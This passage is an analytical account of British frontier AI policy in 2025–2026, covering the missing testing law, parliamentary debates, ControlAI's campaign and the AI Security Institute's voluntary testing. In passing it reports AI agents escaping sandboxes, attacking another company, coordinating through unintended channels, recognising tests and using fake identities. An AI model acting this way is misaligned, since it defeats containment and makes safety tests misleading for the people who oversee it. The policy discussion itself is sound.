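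The remaining explanation is investment. Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, two academics writing in the New Statesman (2025), attributed the government's hesitancy to "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". In the 2026 briefing notes, ministers claimed that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad because of regulatory complexity and a shortage of capital. This is weak evidence against a frontier law, because it mixes two complaints and because a law aimed at a handful of giant developers would not have applied to the start-ups. Delay can also put investors off. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) argued that companies were losing trust because they could not tell what Britain would eventually require of them.

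Kyle had promised that the law would demand no more of large developers than they were already doing, so complying would have been a small burden. They might reasonably have feared that a later government would extend the law. Still, if ministers were protecting investment, they were probably more worried about the US government's reaction than about the work the tests would require.

By the time of the 2026 King's Speech, there was less reason for that worry. Six days earlier, Olson (2026) reported in the Bloomberg column *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills* that Microsoft, Alphabet and Musk's company xAI had agreed to give American officials early access to new models for national security testing. The White House was also exploring ways to set standards. A compulsory British scheme would still have gone further than these voluntary agreements, but Britain would no longer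 have been defending frontier model testing against an American government that disapproved of it. Starmer's ministers left the law out of the speech anyway. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that their successors were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

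## What Britain's opposition parties did about the missing law

Ministers repeatedly missed their own dates for the frontier AI law, and the opposition was only partly responsible for letting them. The Conservative front bench largely agreed with going without the law, but the Liberal Democrats kept asking for it. Much of the remaining pressure came from backbenchers and peers, many of them Labour, who did not speak for their parties.

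### What contesting the delay would have looked like

A British opposition party can make a delay awkward for the government in several ways. The easiest is a front-bench question, which a minister has to answer in public but can answer badly. An amendment to a government bill is harder to dismiss because it can force a vote. Opposition parties also choose the subject of Commons debate on about twenty "opposition days" in each session. Governments can ignore the motions passed on those days, but their MPs have to vote on the record. Finally, a party can put its own version of the law in its manifesto.

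The parties used some of these methods on other AI and technology issues. In spring 2025 Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers helped defeat the government several times over copyright. They backed an amendment by Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. In January 2026 peers supported a Conservative amendment to keep under-16s off social media. Both campaigns had a suitable government bill to amend, but there was no bill on frontier AI. The lack of a suitable bill became a weaker excuse in November 2025, when ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers data centres.

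A party may fail to contest a decision because it agrees with it, is not paying attention or has made a political calculation. Agreement is the easiest to establish when spokespeople have said what they think. Inattention is plausible when hardly anybody in the party raises the subject. Calculation is hard to prove, but one sign of it is that the party attacks a broken promise without offering to keep it.

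### The 2024 manifestos

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Key AI commitments of the major UK political parties* (2024) compared four manifestos, and only Labour's singled out the companies building the most powerful models. The Conservatives offered to continue existing policy, with over £1.5 billion for large computing clusters and research into using them safely. The Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework covering all sectors, and common standards with the United States and the EU for testing and auditing AI. The Greens wanted to take a precautionary approach to regulating AI and to protect workers and artists. The comparison did not include Reform UK or the Scottish National Party (SNP).

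No opposition party in that comparison had promised the law that Labour then failed to deliver. The Liberal Democrats and Greens could reasonably say that their plans were broader, but the Conservatives had proposed nothing similar to voters.

### The Conservatives

As the largest opposition party, the Conservatives had the best chance to embarrass Labour over the pledge. Lord Markham asked for a quick AI bill in January 2025, but a year later the party's front bench sounded much less keen.

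On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative backbencher, opened a Lords debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable. He wanted ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and prevent anyone from developing it in Britain. His colleague Lord Colgrain complained that the government had "stalled" on binding rules and left companies unsure what to prepare for. Viscount Camrose, who had been Sunak's AI minister, spoke for the Conservative front bench. He asked for an agreed international definition of artificial general intelligence, better-coordinated global standards, and more work on aligning AI with human goals, but not for the promised law (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

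Markham explained the party's reluctance three weeks later, in a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). He accepted that the risks were serious and said there was probably no limit to what Britain should spend on checking that models were aligned with human aims. But he thought superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme and that whoever built it first would probably win everything. He therefore believed a one-sided moratorium would help North Korea or al-Qaeda.

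Markham's argument depends on superintelligence being cheap and easy to conceal. Another Conservative, Lord Goldsmith, had given a reason to doubt this in the 8 January debate: the most advanced systems need scarce chips, made with very few machines and installed in enormous data centres, which governments could monitor. In any case, Markham was arguing against a halt to development. Labour had promised a much milder measure, a duty on companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models, which would not stop companies from building them.

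In the Commons, the party concentrated on Europe. On 20 May 2026 Julia Lopez, the shadow technology secretary, asked Liz Kendall to guarantee that Britain would not align with any EU technology rules, "including the AI Act". Kendall promised a "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach, and Lopez complained that this was not a clear answer. The exchange, in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), was about Brexit and competitiveness. Lopez did not ask for a British testing law in either of her questions, but this does not prove that she opposed one, since somebody could want such a law and dislike the EU's version.

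Kemi Badenoch, the party leader, spoke more generally. In July, Koopman (2026) reported in *Kemi Badenoch* that she had warned that AI firms "won't come here" if Britain overregulated, and had also blamed energy costs and weak capital markets.

On the evidence, agreement with Labour best explains why the Conservatives did not press for a law. They had declined to legislate in office, and their spokespeople still treated regulation mainly as a risk to Britain's position. Political calculation probably played a part too, because Colgrain's complaint let the party criticise Labour for uncertainty without committing itself to a law. Inattention is not a good explanation, since Camrose and Markham both knew the subject well.

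### The Liberal Democrats

Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke for the Liberal Democrats in these Lords debates, repeatedly raised the promise. On 8 January he called for binding legislation in place of "advisory powers", and interrupted the minister, Lord Leong, to ask whether regulating only the use of AI gave developers a "free pass". Leong replied that ministers had to be careful about the level at which they regulated. On 29 January Clement-Jones pointed out that there had been no consultation or draft law.

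He made the point most sharply early that year in another exchange, in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*, when he asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously if they "cannot get round even to publishing a consultation". Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, listed what existing regulators were doing and would not speculate about future legislation. In June he called the pledge "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation", and in July he asked again about mandatory standards during Lords questions on AI legislation.

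The party was less insistent in the Commons. On the day that Lopez asked about EU rules, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" near the end of a long question about national strategy, innovation and Britain's lead in AI services. According to Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government had delivered 75% of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. He could easily talk about growth instead of a law because most of the question was about growth.

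The Liberal Democrats kept pressing for a law, though their persistence depended heavily on one peer. They tended to ask for a broader law than Labour had promised. A cross-sector framework would cover frontier models as well as recruitment software and medical tools, which ministers could say existing regulators already handled.

### The Greens, the SNP and Reform UK

All four Green MPs elected in 2024 signed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but the party was less united in its concern about the underlying danger. In the 8 January debate, the Green peer Baroness Bennett said there was "a great deal of hype" about human-level AI, and she spoke mainly about power cuts, undersea cables and unreliable data. She might still favour strict regulation, but for different reasons from Fairfax's.

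Five of the nine SNP MPs elected in 2024 signed too. Most members of a group that small speak for the party on something, so the distinction between front and back bench is not very informative. The SNP's questions about the Action Plan in January 2025 had been about copyright and a supercomputer for Edinburgh. Its MPs seem to have supported a frontier law when asked but to have spent their own time on other matters, which looks more like low priority than agreement with the government.

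No Reform UK MP was on ControlAI's list in May 2026. This is very weak evidence of the party's position, because it had won only five seats in 2024. About 7% of all MPs had signed, so if Reform's five were as likely to sign as anyone else, there was roughly a 70% chance that none of them would have. Reform promised in 2025 to repeal the Online Safety Act, which suggests hostility to regulating technology companies. But that law is about what people see online, and some of its opponents might accept security testing of frontier models. The evidence doesn't show whether Reform agreed with the lack of a law or had not paid attention to the issue.

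### ControlAI's list

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, began approaching British politicians in December 2024. By December 2025 it had more than 100 supporters in Westminster and the devolved legislatures. lgonza and a co-writer, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI, put the number at 125 by May 2026, including 93 at Westminster. About three staff had recruited most of them by briefing politicians individually. Of the politicians they met who did not already support the cause, just under half signed up afterwards.

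The statement on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and calls for Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour MPs who signed it were therefore asking the government to carry out their own party's manifesto.

ControlAI does not give its supporters' parties. Matching the 44 MPs on its list in May 2026 to the parties for which they won their seats gives these figures:

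| Party | MPs elected in July 2024 | MPs on ControlAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| SNP | 9 | 5 |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| SDLP | 2 | 1 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |

More than half the MPs were Labour, but they made up only 6% of the party's MPs. Just one was a Liberal Democrat, which is surprising given how often Clement-Jones raised the subject. The low number may partly reflect whom ControlAI managed to meet, so it is weak evidence that the party was indifferent.

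Conservatives were much more willing to sign in the Lords, where more than a dozen did, including Camrose, who had not asked for the law when he spoke for his party in January. Peers do not face voters and often have no ministerial career ahead of them, which probably makes it easier to depart from the party's position.

Some Labour supporters of the statement were fairly blunt about the delay. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, written from inside the party, blamed it on "competing priorities". In May, Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister on the list, asked Narayan whether it was time to review the voluntary approach to testing. He said only that conversations about further policy were continuing.

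ControlAI had more success with backbenchers than with ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, technology ministers held 314 meetings about AI with the AI industry or its supporters and none with ControlAI, according to a count by lgonza and the co-writer. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but they heard far less from the people who wanted the promised law.

### Lord Holmes's bill and the June debate

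Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbencher, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, before Labour took office. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Holmes describes an AI Authority that would coordinate regulators, find gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. The bill would also turn principles such as safety, transparency and fairness into law, and strengthen duties on labelling and copyright.

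Holmes's proposal is closer to Sunak's 2023 white paper, with legal force added, than to Labour's pledge. Holmes wanted to help people such as a job applicant rejected by an algorithm or a musician whose work a company had used without permission. An AI Authority might well have noticed that nobody could force a frontier developer to submit a model for testing, but Holmes's summary does not include a power to require this.

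On 4 June 2026 Holmes asked the government in a Lords debate what it thought of the case for a cross-sector AI bill. The format was a question for short debate, which lasts about an hour and ends without a vote. His Conservative colleagues disagreed with one another, according to Parallel Parliament (2026):

- Lord Black said legislation was "long overdue".
- Baroness Harding wanted a commission like the one under Mary Warnock in the 1980s, which settled principles for embryo research before the science had caught up.
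- Lord Harper would have accepted a short law telling existing regulators to apply common principles.
- Lord Young said that a growing industry did not need more regulation, and that companies already had a commercial incentive to be safe.

Markham, again on the front bench, opposed a single AI regulator and said he did not know what the government's approach was.

Two Labour peers came closest to asking for the missing law. Baroness Alexander asked when ministers would consult and whether they would require testing of high-risk AI before deployment. Lord Watson, a ControlAI supporter, asked why the government had dropped its commitment on the most powerful models. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had drafted a bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body, as Labour once intended, but not won a place in the ballot for private members' bills.

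Harper pressed Baroness Lloyd on why the government had changed its mind, but he described the original pledge as a plan to legislate "for a cross-sector approach", when Labour had promised rules for a handful of companies. Lloyd replied, in the closing exchange republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), that AI had many applications and that regulators understood their own sectors. This was a reasonable answer to Harper's question, but it didn't address Watson's. Peers who confused the two kinds of law made it easier for Lloyd to avoid explaining what had happened to the narrower one Labour had promised.

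### Alex Sobel's bill

Labour's Alex Sobel first tried to amend a government bill, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* identifies as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In March 2026 he proposed giving the secretary of state a last-resort power to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. lgonza and a co-writer counted 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs backing the proposal, including the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

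An incident in July then helped the campaign. Fortune (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's experimental agents had broken out of its secure test area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities. It would ban their development, restrict work leading toward them, create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, and require ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

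Sobel's bill went far beyond Labour's promise. Kyle had planned to make existing tests compulsory, whereas Sobel wanted to ban a kind of system that nobody had yet built. An MP could consistently support compulsory tests and think the ban premature or unenforceable.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service were among them. The signatories included members of Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, but Stan did not give numbers for each party. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

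Without ministers' support, the bill had very little chance. The Commons sets aside only thirteen Fridays a session for private members' bills, and MPs who do well in a ballot get priority. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP introduce a bill with a short speech but puts it behind the ballot bills. Opponents can keep talking until time runs out, and one MP can block any bill that comes up after that for the day by shouting "object". A bill that starts in the Lords, like Holmes's, needs an MP to adopt it and then faces the same competition for time.

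Such bills are usually meant to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), but they can still supply legal wording and push the government into stating a position. The wording mattered here because ministers had never published a draft of their own. An amendment to a government bill has a better chance, since ministers need that bill to pass. In October ministers added their own clause to the cyber-security bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described the clause as giving them broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. Sobel had chosen the same bill for his amendment seven months earlier, though that does not show that it persuaded ministers.

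## The AI Security Institute: its name, money, access and powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing AI systems by invitation for nearly three years when ministers sought a power to test them in October 2026. Labour inherited the institute from Sunak's government, and the institute's funding and work grew under Labour. But Labour narrowed its public mandate and gave it no legal powers. In September 2026, a leading company released a model without letting the institute test it first.

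### The new name

Peter Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris. According to that day's UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

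Weapons and cyberattacks were already concerns, and the main addition was crime. A new criminal misuse team would study it with the Home Office. The institute would also work with defence scientists and the national security agencies. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

Ministers left loss of control, Sunak's most alarming concern, out of the press release, the version that most journalists would read. But they had not dropped the concern, and ten days later Kyle said in a statement to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

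Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities it had always had. That is only partly right, because bias fell within the government's broad 2023 definition of AI safety, however much time the institute spent on it. But Kyle used "security" in a new sense, to mean protecting the public from AI rather than protecting AI systems. That is much closer to what people in the field had been calling safety.

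Kyle said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. This did not reassure critics. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, where the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

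The complaint about bias is stronger. A biased recruitment system can hurt people today, and after February 2025 the government's best AI testers had no remit to examine such systems. AI Now's objection is weaker as a criticism of the institute itself, because assessing AI is a different job from installing it in the armed forces. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the defence scientists were helping to assess what advanced AI could do in fields with both civilian and military uses.

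Kyle also told Onwurah that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This widened the institute's work but did less for its access than it might seem. Anybody can download an open model, so the institute can test one without the developer's permission after its release, but by then nobody can recall the model.

The American government went further in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, replaced the Biden administration's US AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Like AISI, CAISI tests models for cyber, chemical and biological risks under voluntary agreements. But Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he also told the centre to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.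 Kyle had called reducing AI's risks a condition of growth, while Lutnick treated the old approach as an obstacle to it. Both governments kept testing models after dropping "safety" from their institutes' names.

### Money, staff and research

The official figures for AISI cover different periods and purposes, so they do not add up to a single budget. They do show the direction:

- **2023:** The institute replaced the £100 million taskforce, with a conditional promise of steady funding to the end of the decade.
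- **2024:** The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May.
- **2025:** It gained the criminal misuse team. By October it had tested over 30 models since its foundation, and in December it published its first public analysis of the results.
- **2026:** In January ministers put its funding at £240 million. In June they announced £115 million for an incident response centre and biosecurity, and in the autumn Budget they promised £500 million for a package that included frontier testing.

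The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributed the last figure, £500 million, to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber-defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It came on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. This figure is the hardest to interpret because the announcement gives no separate amount for testing. Protecting schools, hospitals and councils could easily use most of the money, so it would be a mistake to count the whole sum as spending on AI safety.

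Even without it, the institute seems to be large by international standards. It calls itself the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. In AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson called it the "best-funded, best-resourced" body of its kind. Neither source is neutral, but outsiders have praised the institute too. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) called it "highly effective" and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, building evaluation tools that safety non-profits have adopted, and attracting technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

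The institute's research remained broader than its new name suggests. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of tests in areas critical to national security and public safety. In April 2026 the institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, described methods for working out why models sometimes act against their users' intentions. This is alignment research and has little to do with fraud or terrorism.

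The AI Security Institute said that in an experiment that month, its staff put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can act without affecting anything outside. They took precautions to stop the agent from working out where it was, but it identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test could make it look safer than it is.

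That spring the institute also tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model continued an upward trend in "capture the flag" exercises, where the player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The improvement was larger in simulated multi-step attacks, which are closer to real attacks.

Ministers changed their justification for the institute more than the institute changed its work. In 2023, Sunak presented testing mainly as a way to find out whether AI was dangerous. The press release of February 2025 gave much more weight to the economic argument that the institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". When the Trends Report came out, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a similar argument in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that evidence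 would help Britain unlock AI's benefits for growth and public services while keeping "trust and safety front and centre".

### Testing by invitation

The institute cannot demand a model from a developer, so it tests models before release only when developers choose to offer them. Its researchers tell the developer what they find, and the developer can then fix the problems, but the institute cannot delay the release. Ministers' October clause in the cyber-security bill might change part of this, but Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November 2026.

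The arrangement worked well for a long time. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, Narayan told MPs that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. In June a government minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Companies presumably cooperate because they get skilled testing from people with links to the security services, and because refusing might look bad.

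But a company's refusal only looks bad if people hear about it. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. Narayan replied in writing that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to share unreleased models. It also prevents MPs and voters from seeing which companies are keeping their word, which weakens one of the few pressures a voluntary scheme can apply.

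In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out another weakness, which was that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the government and a company disagree about safety. If the institute concluded that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but the developer thought its safeguards were adequate, the institute could argue with the company and warn ministers. Ministers had no specific power to stop the release either.

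The government had other reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. The partnership with Anthropic, which Kyle announced on the day of the renaming, was partly about using AI in public services, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that government agencies would use Claude. A government can properly buy from a company and test its products, as governments do with medicines, but a medicines regulator can withhold approval, whereas AISI depends on the company's goodwill.

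### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute a chance to test it. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites the same newspaper's report of concern inside Whitehall and the institute. No law required Anthropic to share the model, so the company faced no penalty.

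Anthropic did not explain its decision. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that in July the institute had found an earlier model, Mythos 5, using fake identities in a cyber test. Anthropic did not link the two events, and only the timing supports the suspicion that it had tired of embarrassing findings.

Reports over the following weeks suggested that the obstacle was at least partly in Washington. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model and that OpenAI might also withhold one. A grievance over Mythos 5 would not explain OpenAI's behaviour. On 12 October, Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* Narayan's assurance that the institute would keep its early access after "a White House hold".

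If so, the episode was more worrying for Britain than a quarrel with one company would have been. Ministers can try to persuade or embarrass Anthropic, which has an office in London and wants government customers, but they have much less influence over the White House. The committee pointed out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the world's leading models, outside British jurisdiction.

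A law might not have solved the problem. Under the bill that Kyle described in 2024, Anthropic would have had to hand over Mythos 5.1, and releasing it in Britain untested would probably have been unlawful. That would have given the company a good reason to press the White House for permission. But if the White House had refused, Anthropic might have kept the model out of Britain, because the American government would usually matter more to a company facing conflicting demands from the two. Ministers came to fear that a law would make the country lose its access.

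A law would at least have forced Anthropic to choose openly. Under the voluntary system, access stopped without a public explanation, and the public learned about it from a newspaper. Narayan's assurance came six weeks after the release. A British minister's assurance also cannot bind an American company or an American president.

### The institute and Parliament

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, had difficulty arranging a meeting with AISI. Byrne (2026) wrote to its director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September, six days after the release of Mythos 5.1. The committee had asked to meet the institute in July, but nobody confirmed the request until that week, and the date offered fell in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He needed the evidence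 for an inquiry into AI, business and work, and asked for an answer by 15 September.

The scheduling mistake was minor, and the institute may have been busy that week. But Parliament had never passed a law setting out the institute's purpose or what it had to report. Labour's lapsed plan for a statutory body would have let MPs write such duties into law.

Later that month Narayan (2026) replied to a separate letter from Byrne about regulation. He agreed to meet the committee in October and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In its November report, the committee praised AISI's "invaluable work" and warned that its cooperation with companies and its access to talent needed protection.

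Byrne also failed to get information from Anthropic. The company had allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Byrne asked about the parts of METR's report that Anthropic had blacked out. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the committee could not have the omitted material because it was commercially sensitive and might help competitors to speed up. White accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to verify, and added that Anthropic greatly valued its work with AISI.

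Anthropic was fairly open by the industry's standards, since it had given METR access. But the company decided which outsiders saw the evidence, and they did not include a parliamentary committee.

### "Significant limitations"

The institute had more influence inside government than its lack of powers suggests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also Keir Starmer's AI adviser. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Leung said she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with institutions such as governments.

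On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, with a similar worry. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Downing Street published the next day, de Zoete and Burnikell warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors thought self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain.

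In February 2025 the government left loss of control out of the press release about the institute's new name, but by November 2026 the institute was warning a prime minister about it. The warning also matters for testing, because discovering that a model is dangerous helps much less if nobody has a dependable way to make it safe.

The public saw the letter because Burnham had asked the institute to publish it. A prime minister who disliked the message could presumably have kept it private, since the institute is part of the government and has no independent legal status. Burnham responded by offering the institute's expertise to other countries and asking it to publish details of new international standards. He also invited AI companies to let it evaluate their models, which was still voluntary.

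### Did the new name help?

On a favourable account, the renaming protected the institute politically. Kyle adopted the language of national security less than a month after Trump returned to office, when ministers were trying to avoid a dispute with Washington. He also distanced the institute from arguments about bias and free speech, which were politically toxic in Washington. The institute then gained money, work on crime and the attention of two prime ministers, while continuing to study loss of control. This is consistent with protection but does not prove it, because AI improved so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that ministers might have given more money to an institute with any name.

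Critics can fairly say that the name change narrowed the institute's mandate, at least on bias. But the change does not explain the institute's lack of powers, because it had none under its old name either. Ministers were still promising to legislate in February 2025, and the institute lacks powers because that law was not passed. It would have been just as unable to demand access to Mythos 5.1 if it were still called the AI Safety Institute.

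The institute's success may have made it easier for ministers to put off legislation, because they could point to its work when asked about compulsory testing. In October 2025 an MP asked the government to assess how mandatory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. Narayan began his answer by describing the tests AISI was already running with companies that had volunteered.

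## The Burnham government: safety language without a law

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. By the end of November he was warning, as Sunak had in 2023, that people could lose control of AI. Six days after the warning, his business secretary rejected the kind of testing law Labour had promised. Starmer's ministers could delay the bill without obviously contradicting themselves, because they seldom called the danger urgent. Burnham's ministers did call it urgent, so they needed a different reason not to legislate.

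### A new minister in the cabinet

The new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run AI policy since 2023. Science joined business and trade in an enlarged department under Jonathan Reynolds. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, but kept a role in Reynolds's department. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that an urgent question in the Lords put ministers under pressure to clarify their funding and strategy for AI and science.

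Burnham also gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, which he said had "lifted the level of the conversation about artificial intelligence", according to AJ Bell. In September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked him in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help keep people safer.

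Access to American models was already a worry in Burnham's first week. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that nobody could be sure whether Britain would get the most advanced AI, or on what terms. They counted the institute's early access to models as an advantage for both security and growth. By December, ministers were using the fear of losing access as an argument against a law.

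### Agents acting beyond their instructions

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to the Commons on 7 September, described AI incidents over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things their operators had not intended. One agent exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through unintended channels.

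Narayan stressed that all the incidents had happened during testing or development, sometimes after the operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards. He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. This is reassuring about the technology but less so about voluntary safety, because two of the world's leading developers and the government's own testers had all failed to contain their agents with methods already available.

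He also warned that AI could pose a significant risk to the public if its abilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it. His remedies were mostly cyber-security measures, including £210 million to protect public services and £90 million over three years for the wider economy. On legal duties, he offered only to consider whether a forthcoming statutory code of practice, among other cyber-security guidance, should cover autonomous AI in more detail. He wrote that the risks crossed borders and that "no country can address them alone".

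Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, had asked him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. The attack on Hugging Face had prompted her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She also wrote that Matt Clifford, author of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, had a clear conflict of interest because he was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the public research agency.

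In his September reply to Liam Byrne about regulation, Narayan also said that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject. He enclosed an article he had written for The Times to explain the government's approach. More than two years after the manifesto, the government still had no consultation paper.

### The claim that Britain had already banned superintelligence

Narayan took some AI risks much more seriously than others. At Labour's conference in late September, he said that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). He worried about cyberattacks, AI making biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and models going beyond their instructions. But he thought it took some severe jumps in logic to get from these risks to a threat to humanity's existence.

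At another conference event, Narayan argued against legislating by saying that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese reported that Narayan therefore saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers Breese consulted did not think copyright law went that far. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. One that uses other people's work without permission may face a civil lawsuit, but has probably not committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing cited the closest British test, Getty Images' case against the image-generation company Stability AI. Getty dropped its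 claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

Even if Narayan had been right about the law, this would have been a poor reason to do without a bill. The government had spent two years trying to remove both obstacles. It had consulted on changing copyright to help AI developers, and it planned to expand public computing capacity twentyfold. Neither obstacle affects a model that a company trains in California and sells in Britain, and Labour had written its pledge with companies like that in mind.

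### Narayan's speech of 12 October

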